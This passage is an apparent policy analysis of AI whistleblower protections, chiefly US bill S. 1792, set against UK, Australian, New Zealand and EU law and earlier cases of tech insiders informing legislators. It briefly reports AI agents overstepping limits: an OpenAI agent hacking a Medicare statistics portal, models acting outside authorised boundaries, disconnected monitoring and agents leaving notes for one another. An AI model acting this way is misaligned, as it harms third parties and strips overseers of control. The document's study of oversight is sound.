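Under S. 1792, employees have 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation, and they can sue only after doing so. The bill sets no deadline of its own for the complaint, so the limit comes from the aviation safety law whose procedure it adopts. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedure but sets its own limit of 180 days. Lawsuits under the bill have a longer deadline, which Gitau and colleagues describe as six years from the retaliation or three years from the discovery of the relevant facts, whichever is later, and never more than ten. Legal 500 contrasts the six-year period with the three years that federal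 employees generally have.

A court might interpret the law in a way that avoids this problem, but lawyers would be unlikely to advise an employee to rely on that. If the engineer discovered after nine months that a supposed reorganisation had been retaliation, the six-year period might not help her. Congress could fix the problem by adding one sentence.

An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. It is unclear whether lost pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic was about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If the engineer earned that much, half of it in shares, and was out of work for two years, her doubled back pay would be about $2.2 million with the shares and $1.1 million without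 them, less whatever she had earned elsewhere.

### Contracts and arbitration

Employees could not sign away their rights under the bill, and an employer could not make them go through arbitration before seeking relief. Gitau and colleagues conclude that a company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. That is a plausible reading, but the bill does not cancel such agreements or expressly forbid a company to sue over them. An employee who was sued would have to argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, which the bill forbids during and after employment.

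S. 1792 also would not give an employee who reports a danger any immunity under trade secret law. She could try to use the existing federal immunity, but it requires a suspected violation of law. The bill would label a company's failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" without making that failure illegal, so the label alone probably would not qualify her for the immunity.

### The bill's progress in Congress

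Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by another Republican, Bill Cassidy. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. A year after the bill was introduced, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed the referral to Cassidy's committee as the bill's last action.

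In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to bypass the committee by proposing almost the same protections in an amendment, SA 6115, to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as a bill it has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so the two texts may differ less than that suggests.

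In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but the attempt failed. Legal 500 names no objector and gives no reason, and a senator can block such a request privately, without explaining why. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how many senators oppose the bill. In the Senate's last week before the election recess, members of both parties blocked a range of bills in this way, including one on children's safety online, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026).

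One senator did publicly explain an objection that month, although it was to a different AI bill. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked a proposal by Senator John Kennedy to require developers to install an emergency "kill switch". Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul argued Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors' prescription software would need a switch. He proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay. Paul's argument would not apply easily to S. 1792, which imposes no rules on how anyone builds AI. If anything, it supports Grassley's case, since hearing from the people who build AI would help Congress understand it.

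S. 1792 was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill's contents as of 1 December, with much of the attention on a push for new limits on chip exports. The whistleblower amendment would become law only if the final text included it. If neither measure passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

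### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a broader proposal that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, would also protect whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues write that this draft, S. 1792 and the defence amendment would all protect internal and external reports, require only a reasonable belief and bar forced arbitration. They consider S. 1792 the strongest of the three.

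Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft so different committees could handle its parts. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, and that the rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's summary of that act includes incident reports and outside reviews but no employee protections, so it is unclear what happened to the draft's whistleblower protections.

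The draft could also remove protections. For three years, it would override state laws on how developers build AI models, and Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Depending on the final wording, the engineer could lose SB 53's employee protections and its anonymous internal channel. New York's Labor Law 740, which is more general, would be more likely to survive. S. 1792 does not override any state law, and in a December 2025 letter a coalition of whistleblower groups supported it and opposed federal preemption. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

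### New York City's proposed rewards

One of the ten bills at the New York City Council's 5 October hearing would pay whistleblowers a share of penalties. S. 1792 offers no reward, although Legal 500 notes that an employee who exposes fraud against the federal government may be able to claim one under the False Claims Act. The SEC pays between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected to people whose information leads to large penalties.

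A reward could persuade someone to speak up when doing so would otherwise lose her several years' pay. But the reward is a share of a penalty, so it depends on a violation that the city has the power to punish. The engineer would earn nothing for reporting lawful conduct. A reward also gives employers an easy way to question a witness's motives, and someone has to know the witness's name to pay her, although the SEC lets people apply anonymously through a lawyer until then.

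### Objections and proposed changes

Most published criticism of S. 1792 comes from people who want a stronger version. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI saw no giveaway to industry in the bill and thought that at most it "doesn't go far enough". The institute's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes whistleblower laws in general as "minimally burdensome to industry".

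The main interest weighing against these protections is companies' trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* acknowledges that legislators have to consider this interest, but argues that S. 1792 protects more people than California's law while still safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. The bill's short list of recipients supports the claim about employers, since the bill does not protect anyone who gives a company's secrets to a newspaper or a competitor.

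In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues identified three gaps that the current proposals share. The first concerns employees who have not yet spoken. An employee may stay silent because she doesn't know that her confidentiality agreement is unenforceable, or can't afford to find out. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and penalise companies for imposing such agreements. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Companies still write these agreements, so a ban would probably reduce the problem without ending it.

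Their second concern is that the bills protect only people a company pays. Volunteer testers and academics study models through accounts that the developer can close. An employee of an outside evaluator such as METR would have a claim if METR fired her for reporting a danger, but not if the developer cut off her access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would include invited evaluators, but not academics with only ordinary user accounts.

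The remaining gap is equity. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to state that taking back an employee's shares is a form of retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would also include shares in the doubled back pay. Their July paper proposes several other changes:

| Problem | Proposed change | What it would do for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The bill ignores state law | Cover violations of state laws on AI | Protect her if the company had broken the safety framework that SB 53 makes binding |
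| Cases take years | Let a court order temporary relief | Perhaps keep her in her job during the case |
| An employer can end visa sponsorship | Treat this as retaliation and allow the worker to stay for up to two years, renewable during the case | Nothing, unless she is on a work visa |
| Companies face no fine | A penalty of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue per violation | Deter her employer, without paying her anything |
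| Managers face no personal penalty | Up to one year in prison, or five in serious cases | Make individual managers more cautious |
| Official channels may fail | Protect disclosure to the public if they do, or if the danger is imminent | Give her another option if Congress ignored her |

For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, the fine could reach $50 million, far more than any likely award of back pay. The criminal penalties would be harder to defend, because the proposed wording treats a case as serious whenever the employee had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Most of the safety reports the bill is meant to protect disclose such a danger, so a manager could face five years in prison for an illegal but otherwise ordinary dismissal.

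Gitau and colleagues also suggest presuming retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. This would most help people who report in confidence. At present, the engineer would have to show that her employer suspected her of reporting. With the presumption, the company would have to show that it had another reason or did not know about her report. However, a company that knew nothing of a report could also have to defend a routine dismissal.

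### Secure intake and secrecy of names

S. 1792 would ban retaliation by employers, but it would not create an office or secure form for the engineer to report to Congress, or require Congress to keep her name secret. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, filing a complaint with the Labor Department would reveal her identity. The Dodd-Frank Act, by contrast, requires the SEC to protect the identities of people who report to it, with some exceptions.

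Neither the July paper nor the August article proposes a confidential channel into Congress. The closest thing to an intake system is in H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary programme and a national database for reports of AI flaws. The House Science Committee's summary of the bill mentions no protection for the names of people who report, and NIST, as a federal agency, is subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

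S. 1792 might indirectly help keep AI employees' identities secret when they report dangers to the House. Clause 21, the House's ban on exposing whistleblowers, may not cover them now because no whistleblower law is specific to AI employees. S. 1792 would create one. If it passed, a House member who publicly named such an employee without their consent would probably break the rule, though the clause's other limits would remain.

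### The engineer's case under S. 1792

Suppose S. 1792 were already law when the engineer learned that monitoring had been off during the training run. She tells House committee staff, the committee mentions the run in a letter, and two months later her employer dismisses her in a reorganisation. She works for a company the bill covers and reported to a recipient it lists. Under the California laws that apply to her now, she would probably have no claim.

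Her case would then depend on what the company did about the gap. If it noticed the gap the next day, checked the logs and made sure that later runs had a working monitor, she would struggle to show that she reasonably believed it had failed to respond to a danger. She would have a much better case if the company still trained capable agents without a monitor, or if her manager had told the team not to record the gap. Staff could help by asking about the company's response in their first conversation with her, so that her report covers it.

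The engineer could strengthen her case by complaining to her manager before contacting Congress, and the bill would protect that complaint too. A dismissive reply would be evidence that the company had failed to address her concern, and the company could not later deny knowing about it. But complaining would also make her the most obvious suspect among the twelve when the committee's letter arrived.

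## How other countries treat reports to members of parliament

S. 1792 would let an engineer at an AI company report a danger directly to a member of Congress. British workers have had a similar right since 2014. Australian law requires company employees to report to a regulator before going to a member of parliament (MP), and European Union law mostly does the same. New Zealand's whistleblower law excludes MPs as recipients of reports.

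### The United Kingdom

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who make a "qualifying disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of failure. These include crimes, breaches of legal duties and danger to anyone's health or safety, so a disclosure about a lawful but dangerous practice can qualify. The failure can happen in Britain or abroad, so a disclosure by a worker in London can qualify even if it concerns models their company trains in American data centres.

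The worker also has to choose a suitable recipient, such as her employer, a lawyer or a "prescribed person". Most prescribed persons are regulators, and ministers decide who is on the list. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2014* added members of the House of Commons from 6 April 2014. Before then, someone who told an MP normally had to meet the stricter tests for telling a journalist. A replacement list, *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*, took effect that October and kept MPs alongside 60 regulators, according to theHRDIRECTOR, a trade magazine. Members of the Scottish Parliament joined the list in 2022, but members of the House of Lords are not on it.

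A regulator can receive reports only about its own field, whereas an MP can receive reports about any matter on the list. The worker must reasonably believe that her report concerns one of those matters and that what she says is substantially true. She does not have to tell her manager first.

#### An employee of Google DeepMind

Suppose the engineer works for Google DeepMind in London and emails her MP about the unmonitored run. The list has no AI regulator, but it includes the Health and Safety Executive, which covers dangers to the public from work activities. Her report could fall into that category.

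She would find it harder to show that the run put anyone in danger. Under the Act, her information must tend to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal read "likely", elsewhere in the same list, as "more probable than not". If a tribunal read it that way here, one harmless run would almost certainly fail the test, and even a regular practice of unmonitored training might fail. This could be stricter than the American standard of a substantial and specific danger, under which a less probable harm can count if it is serious enough.

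She could avoid the question by showing that DeepMind had broken a legal duty, but few duties apply to how a company trains a model. In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) note that Britain has no dedicated AI Act, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended one in September.

If her report qualifies, DeepMind cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop it. If the company dismisses her, she has seven days to ask an employment tribunal to order DeepMind to keep paying her until the case ends, and compensation has no upper limit. But she must show that the report was the main reason for her dismissal, whereas American employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need to show only that their report contributed.

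Her MP has no duty under the Act to reply, investigate or keep her name secret. The government's business department told workers in its 2014 guidance, *Blowing the whistle to a prescribed person*, that they could go to an MP, but most MPs' offices are small and have no technical staff. Freedom of information law does not apply to an individual MP's files, so DeepMind could not use it to request her email. No one can say how often workers use this route, because MPs are exempt from the yearly reports on disclosures that *The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* require from most prescribed persons.

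#### Evidence to a select committee

The engineer could instead write to a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines a subject or a government department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee would be an obvious choice. A committee can publish her evidence without her name, or read it without publishing it. It can also question her in private, much as a US committee can in a closed session. She has to ask for this in advance, and the committee decides. Its staff normally need her name and contact details even if the public never sees them.

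Committee evidence has much stronger legal protection than an email to an MP. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689, the model for the American Speech or Debate Clause, prevents courts from questioning "proceedings in Parliament", which include evidence to committees. DeepMind could not sue the engineer over her evidence, whether or not the danger met the test in the Employment Rights Act. If she repeated the facts to a newspaper, Article 9 would not protect what she said there.

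A letter to an MP probably isn't a proceeding in Parliament. In 1957 the MP George Strauss wrote to a minister criticising the London Electricity Board, which threatened to sue him for libel. The Commons voted 218 to 213 the following year that his letter was not a proceeding. An employee's private email to her MP is even less connected to parliamentary business.

In the UK, punishing a witness for giving evidence to Parliament is contempt of Parliament. In 1892 the House of Commons summoned directors of the Cambrian Railways, which had dismissed a stationmaster, John Hood, after he told a committee about railway workers' hours. The Speaker reprimanded the directors. Parliament then made it a crime to punish someone for giving evidence to a parliamentary committee, and allowed the court to award the witness compensation for a lost job. That law is still in force, but prosecutors have hardly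 ever used it.

The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666, and lawyers doubt that it still could. In 2019 it found the political adviser Dominic Cummings in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee, but only reprimanded him. Such a penalty probably wouldn't worry a large AI company, though the publicity might.

Committees have more power over people who are physically in Britain. In November 2018 the Commons used this power on Ted Kramer, an American software executive visiting London. He had internal Facebook documents from a lawsuit in California, where a court had sealed them. After an official went to his hotel and Parliament warned him of possible punishment, Kramer handed them over, and a committee published many of them. His company then had to answer to the California court. Similarly, a British committee could protect a DeepMind engineer's evidence while a court in another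 country still treated it as a breach.

### Australia

Since 2019, section 1317AAD of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII) has protected company employees who report to a federal, state or territory MP, but only if they have already told a regulator. The same rule applies to reports to journalists.

For what the Act calls a public interest disclosure, the employee must take these steps:

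1. She makes a protected report to a regulator. Whistleblowing Service's *Whistleblower rights and protections* names the two main ones, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise companies and banks. A report to her employer does not count as this first step.
2. She waits at least 90 days.
3. If she has no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is dealing with the problem, and reasonable grounds to believe that telling an MP is in the public interest, she writes to the regulator. Her letter has to identify the first report and state that she intends to make a public interest disclosure.
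4. She tells the MP no more than is necessary to explain the misconduct.

An emergency disclosure has no waiting period. The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information concerns "a substantial and imminent danger" to someone's health or safety or to the natural environment. She still has to report to the regulator first and give it written notice, and she may tell the MP only enough to explain the danger. She could probably complete these steps in one day.

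If the engineer worked in Sydney, she might qualify for the ordinary route, because the Act covers conduct that endangers the public as well as illegal conduct. She would struggle to use the emergency route for a run that had already ended without harm, because the danger must be "imminent", which is a stricter requirement than the "specific" danger in American laws.

If someone follows these steps, her employer cannot sue her over the disclosure or enforce her confidentiality agreement against it. An MP who reveals her identity without permission may commit an offence, but would be immune for naming her in a parliamentary debate.

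#### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how slowly a government can learn of an incident when it relies on the company to report it. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and obtained some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until four weeks later, on 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

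If one of them had worked in Australia and reported the breach to ASIC on 12 August, the 90 days would have ended on 10 November. By then the prime minister had revealed the breach, and MPs had questioned OpenAI about it. The government announced that same day that it would introduce mandatory safety rules for frontier AI companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). An emergency disclosure would have been hard to justify, because OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

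The employee would have had a quicker option from 20 August, when Parliament created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes the committee as part of a wider debate on AI policy, and the breach was not yet public when Parliament created it. The employee could have made a confidential submission to the committee without first reporting to a regulator. The submission could have reached MPs three weeks before OpenAI emailed the government.

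#### Protection for committee witnesses

Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 makes it an offence to threaten someone over evidence to a federal parliamentary committee, or to injure or penalise them for giving it. This should cover dismissal. The Act also bans unauthorised disclosure of evidence that a committee has taken in private. An individual can go to prison for up to six months for either offence. Later rules have increased the fine for a company from the original A$25,000, but it is still trivial for an AI developer.

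A court cannot use a witness's evidence to decide whether she broke a contract, because the Act treats both oral evidence and documents submitted to a committee as proceedings in Parliament. The protection is less clear when someone gives information to a single MP. *Parliamentary Privilege and Public Interest Disclosures* (Rodrigues, 2010) examines when MPs' immunities extend to the people who inform them. In *O'Chee v Rowley* (1997), a Queensland appeal court held that a senator could refuse to produce documents in a lawsuit if he had kept them for Senate business. As in the United States, an insider is better protected once a legislator has started to use what she sent.

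Committees can also withhold a submitter's name. The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists the submissions to a 2024 Senate inquiry on AI, and the seventh appears as "Name Withheld". The entry does not show whether the submitter worked for an AI company.

There is no public sign that the 2026 joint committee took evidence on the Medicare breach in private. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* describes that week's sessions as public hearings. The committee may still have held a private session, since committees can hear witnesses without announcing it.

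Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Parliament later obtained almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. These messages show that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. They could not have alerted anyone in August, because the government did not yet know about the breach.

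### New Zealand

New Zealand's *Protected Disclosures (Protection of Whistleblowers) Act 2022* would cover the engineer's information better than most of the laws discussed so far. It protects reports of a "serious risk" to public health or public safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law, and it applies to private companies, contractors and volunteers. But she has to report either to her own organisation or to an "appropriate authority", which the Act defines to exclude ministers and MPs.

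The Act gives no reason for the exclusion, which also appeared in the 2000 law it replaced. MPs may be excluded because they are poorly placed to follow the Act's rules for recipients. Within 20 working days, a recipient should acknowledge the report, check whether the employee has made it elsewhere, and investigate it, refer it or explain why no action is needed. An MP usually has no power to investigate a company. Recipients must also use their "best endeavours" to keep the employee's identity confidential, but no court could punish an MP for naming her in a parliamentary debate.

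An earlier case may also have influenced lawmakers. In 1993 Neil Pugmire, a psychiatric nurse, warned the health minister by letter that hospitals could not detain some dangerous patients. He later sent the letter to Phil Goff, an opposition MP, who made it public. Pugmire's employer suspended him for breaching patient confidentiality. In response, Goff proposed a whistleblower law, but the Act Parliament eventually passed would not have protected a nurse who wrote to an opposition MP.

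An employee may take a report to a minister if the first recipient fails to deal with the problem. The Ombudsman, an independent official who answers to Parliament, can receive a report at any time. An employee can also ask someone in confidence for advice on how to report without losing protection, and the Act does not prevent that person from being an MP. The Act's examples of authorities do not include an AI regulator, so an AI company employee would probably choose the Ombudsman or WorkSafe, the workplace safety agency.

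Anyone who reports to the right recipient is immune from civil, criminal and disciplinary proceedings over the report, and contracts cannot override this immunity. If an employer dismisses someone who made a report, it has to prove that the report was not a substantial reason for the dismissal. The Act also protects people whom an employer wrongly suspects of making a report, which would help the engineer's eleven colleagues.

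The exclusion does not affect parliamentary privilege, so the engineer could still give evidence to a select committee. New Zealand's committees can hear a witness in private or in secret. Private evidence normally becomes public when the committee reports, while secret evidence stays closed unless the House of Representatives releases it.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. An employee can report a breach of EU law to her company or directly to an authority, and the authority normally has three months to give her feedback, or six in complicated cases. In Ireland, where several American AI companies have offices, the *Protected Disclosures (Amendment) Act 2022* sets out these channels and creates a Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who can pass a report to the right authority.

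The Directive does not list legislators as recipients. Its preamble mentions "elected officials" together with the media and campaign groups, as people through whom an employee might make information public. The Directive protects public disclosure only in certain cases:

- she has already reported to an authority, which did not take appropriate action in time;
- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest;
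- she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success.

This fits a confidential conversation badly, because if the engineer tells a member of the European Parliament about the run in confidence, she has neither made it public nor reported it to an authority. A court might apply the rules on public disclosure, as the preamble suggests, or decide that the Directive does not protect the conversation. National law may offer more protection, so she would need legal advice in the country where she works.

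#### What changed in August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended the Directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Before then, an employee had to connect her report to another field the Directive covered, such as product safety or data protection. Also on 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models.

An employee at a developer's Dublin office, for example, is now protected for reporting the company if she reasonably believes it has broken the AI Act. If the company then punishes her, a court must presume that her report was the reason unless the company proves otherwise.

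However, the Directive still does not cover a danger that breaks no rule. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include losing control of a model. Training an agent without a monitor might breach that duty, especially if the company had told the Commission that it monitored such runs. There might be no breach if the company had other safeguards.

#### The AI Office's reporting tool

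The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can report anonymously, write in any official EU language and attach files. The tool encrypts each report and gives the insider a secure inbox, where they can answer the Office's questions without revealing who they are.

This solves one of the main problems with anonymous reports to Congress. AI Office specialists can also understand the engineer's answers better than most MPs' aides can. But the tool cannot stop her employer from narrowing the source to twelve people.

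It is also a channel to a regulator, not to the European Parliament. Members of parliament may learn from the Commission that it is investigating a company, but the engineer cannot count on her report reaching them. If she thinks the AI Act itself is too weak, she would have to tell a legislator separately, and her protection would be much less certain.

An employee in California could fill in the form, but EU law would probably not stop her American employer from dismissing her. The US immunity for disclosing trade secrets almost certainly does not cover reports to foreign officials. She would therefore take a greater legal risk by writing to Brussels, London or Canberra than by telling a member of Congress the same thing.

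### Ordinary recipients, last resort or not at all

The table compares the designs and a separate law in Queensland. The Directive's preamble says that information should reach the people best able to resolve a risk early. The other provisions come without stated reasons, so the table gives the most likely ones.

| Law | Role of legislators | What the employee must do first | Reason for the design |
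|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ordinary recipients | Nothing | People already take problems at work to their MP |
| Queensland, public sector only | Ordinary recipients who can refer a report | Nothing | An MP can pass the report to a body with the power to act |
| Australia, companies | Last resort | Tell a regulator, then wait 90 days or show an emergency | The regulator gets time to act, and the employee has an alternative if it doesn't |
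| European Union | Probably treated like the media | Usually report to an authority, unless an exception applies | Authorities can investigate while keeping names and business secrets confidential |
| New Zealand | Excluded | Not applicable | MPs cannot investigate companies and might publicise the report |

Queensland's experience supports making MPs ordinary recipients of whistleblower reports. Toni Hoffman, a nurse at Bundaberg Base Hospital, had complained to managers for many months about the hospital's director of surgery. In 2005 she went to her local MP, Rob Messenger, who raised the matter in the state parliament, and public inquiries followed. Queensland's whistleblower law did not then protect reports to MPs, but the state later changed the law to protect them.

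MPs in Queensland now have a limited role. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Information for Members of Parliament, their role as a 'proper authority'* explains that they can receive a report but do not investigate it under the Act. After assessing the risks, they may refer it to a public body that can investigate. The Ombudsman's *A Member of Parliament's role, as a 'proper authority'* adds that parliamentary rules guide MPs on how to protect the person's identity when they mention a report in Parliament. This answers part of New Zealand's likely objection to MPs receiving reports, although the Queensland law covers only wrongdoing in the public sector.

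Requiring employees to report to a regulator first makes sense if there is one that understands the problem. The EU now has such a body for AI. Australia plans to create one, but for now an AI engineer there would have to report an unmonitored training run to a financial regulator and wait three months before telling an MP. The delay is even harder to justify when the dangerous conduct is legal, because the regulator may have no power to act, while the legislature could change the law.

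An ordinary right to tell any MP also has a drawback, because Britain has 650 MPs, no common system for them to receive reports, and no statutory duty on them to keep a worker's name secret. A parliament could protect reports to a committee's staff from the start, require those staff to keep the employee's name secret, and keep the waiting period for reports to individual members. An AI employee could then reach legislators within a day, and her employer would have less reason to fear that a politician would reveal its secrets in a debate.

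## What legislators have done with information from AI insiders

A legislator who receives an AI company employee's report can write to the company, hold a hearing, draft a bill or do nothing. No publicly known case shows Congress acting on a strictly confidential report from an AI insider. The closest evidence comes from Facebook (now Meta) employees who took internal documents to Congress, and from AI researchers who mostly spoke under their own names after leaving their jobs.

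### Frances Haugen and Facebook

In August 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked Facebook whether its own research had found that its products could harm young people's mental health. The company's six-page reply left out its internal studies. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had left Facebook in May, had copies of some of them. In one, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

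Haugen gave documents to The Wall Street Journal, the SEC and Congress. At a hearing on 30 September, before the public knew Haugen's name, Blumenthal used her material to question Facebook's head of safety. Haugen identified herself on television three days later, and on 5 October she testified to the subcommittee Blumenthal chaired.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied that the company put profit before safety. A spokeswoman pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had not worked on the subjects senators asked about. Those would have been good reasons to doubt her expert opinion, but she relied mainly on what Facebook's own researchers had written.

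Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram on 27 September, after the newspaper articles but before Haugen testified. State attorneys general opened an investigation that November, and in October 2023 thirty-three states jointly sued Meta. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a children's online safety bill that Blumenthal and Blackburn had written, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Facebook did not sue Haugen, who became a full-time campaigner.

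### The Meta researchers of 2025

In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that two current and two former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children's safety in virtual reality. Whistleblower Aid, which had represented Haugen, helped them. Of the four, only the former employees, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 9 September.

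Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, a manager had the recording and notes deleted. Meta replied that the whistleblowers had used a few examples to construct a false story, that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues since 2022, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That law could explain the deletion, but not the advice in some of the documents that researchers should avoid words such as "illegal" when describing their findings.

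This is the closest known parallel to the engineer's situation, because people still working at a technology company gave Congress evidence without appearing in public. But two of their former colleagues were willing to testify for them. If the engineer is the only one of the twelve who wants to talk, the committee would have to find another way to present her evidence.

### OpenAI insiders in 2024

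In July 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI about its employment agreements and asked for answers by 13 August, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI replied by defending its safety work in general terms. Other lawmakers also wrote to the company that summer, including Grassley and two Massachusetts Democrats, Warren and Trahan, who cited a New York Times article about insiders' warnings.

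OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October. The senators may have hastened it, but the company was also under pressure from the insiders, the newspapers and the complaint to the SEC.

On 17 September 2024, four people who had left AI companies or their boards testified by name to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI's technical staff in February, said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

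OpenAI had no witness at the hearing, so senators could not ask the company to confirm or deny what Saunders had said. His claim may have influenced S. 1792, a bill introduced eight months later that would protect reports of security lapses much like the one he described. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican in 2024, co-sponsored the bill. But people in the industry had worried about stolen models for years, so the wording could have come from somewhere else.

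### Casar's letters to OpenAI

Rep. Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 10 August 2026 about the Hugging Face breach, asking the company to publish its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* claims that every fact Congress was asking about came from the companies' own blog posts. That is mostly true, but the letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) also draws on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and on Reuters reports about disconnected monitoring and about notes that agents had left for one another.

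The sixth question was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. OpenAI answered the letter on 31 August, a week late, and mostly referred the lawmakers to a conference talk, a blog post and reports that it or others had already published. In his reply of 2 September, Casar complained that a footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them.

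Anthropic had also received a letter about hacking incidents involving its own models. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says Anthropic didn't address how often its models had acted outside their authorised boundaries in the past year. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. Neither appears to have published full answers.

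The lawmakers had asked the right question in August, but they learned of the two employees' emails about monitoring from The New York Times in late September. Similarly, in 2021 Facebook left its internal studies out of its answer to Blumenthal and Blackburn. Blumenthal could hold a hearing within weeks because he chaired a subcommittee, while Casar could only send another letter.

On 29 October, Casar and nineteen colleagues asked OpenAI what information the three researchers dismissed that month had shared, why this justified firing them, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they also wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to continue pausing its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Neither OpenAI nor Casar's office appears to have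 published a reply by the 13 November deadline, although the company may have answered privately.

In a spoken answer to New York City Council members about the dismissals, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that she had not been involved in the decision and that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

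### Jacob Coxon and the employees who spoke to Axios

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

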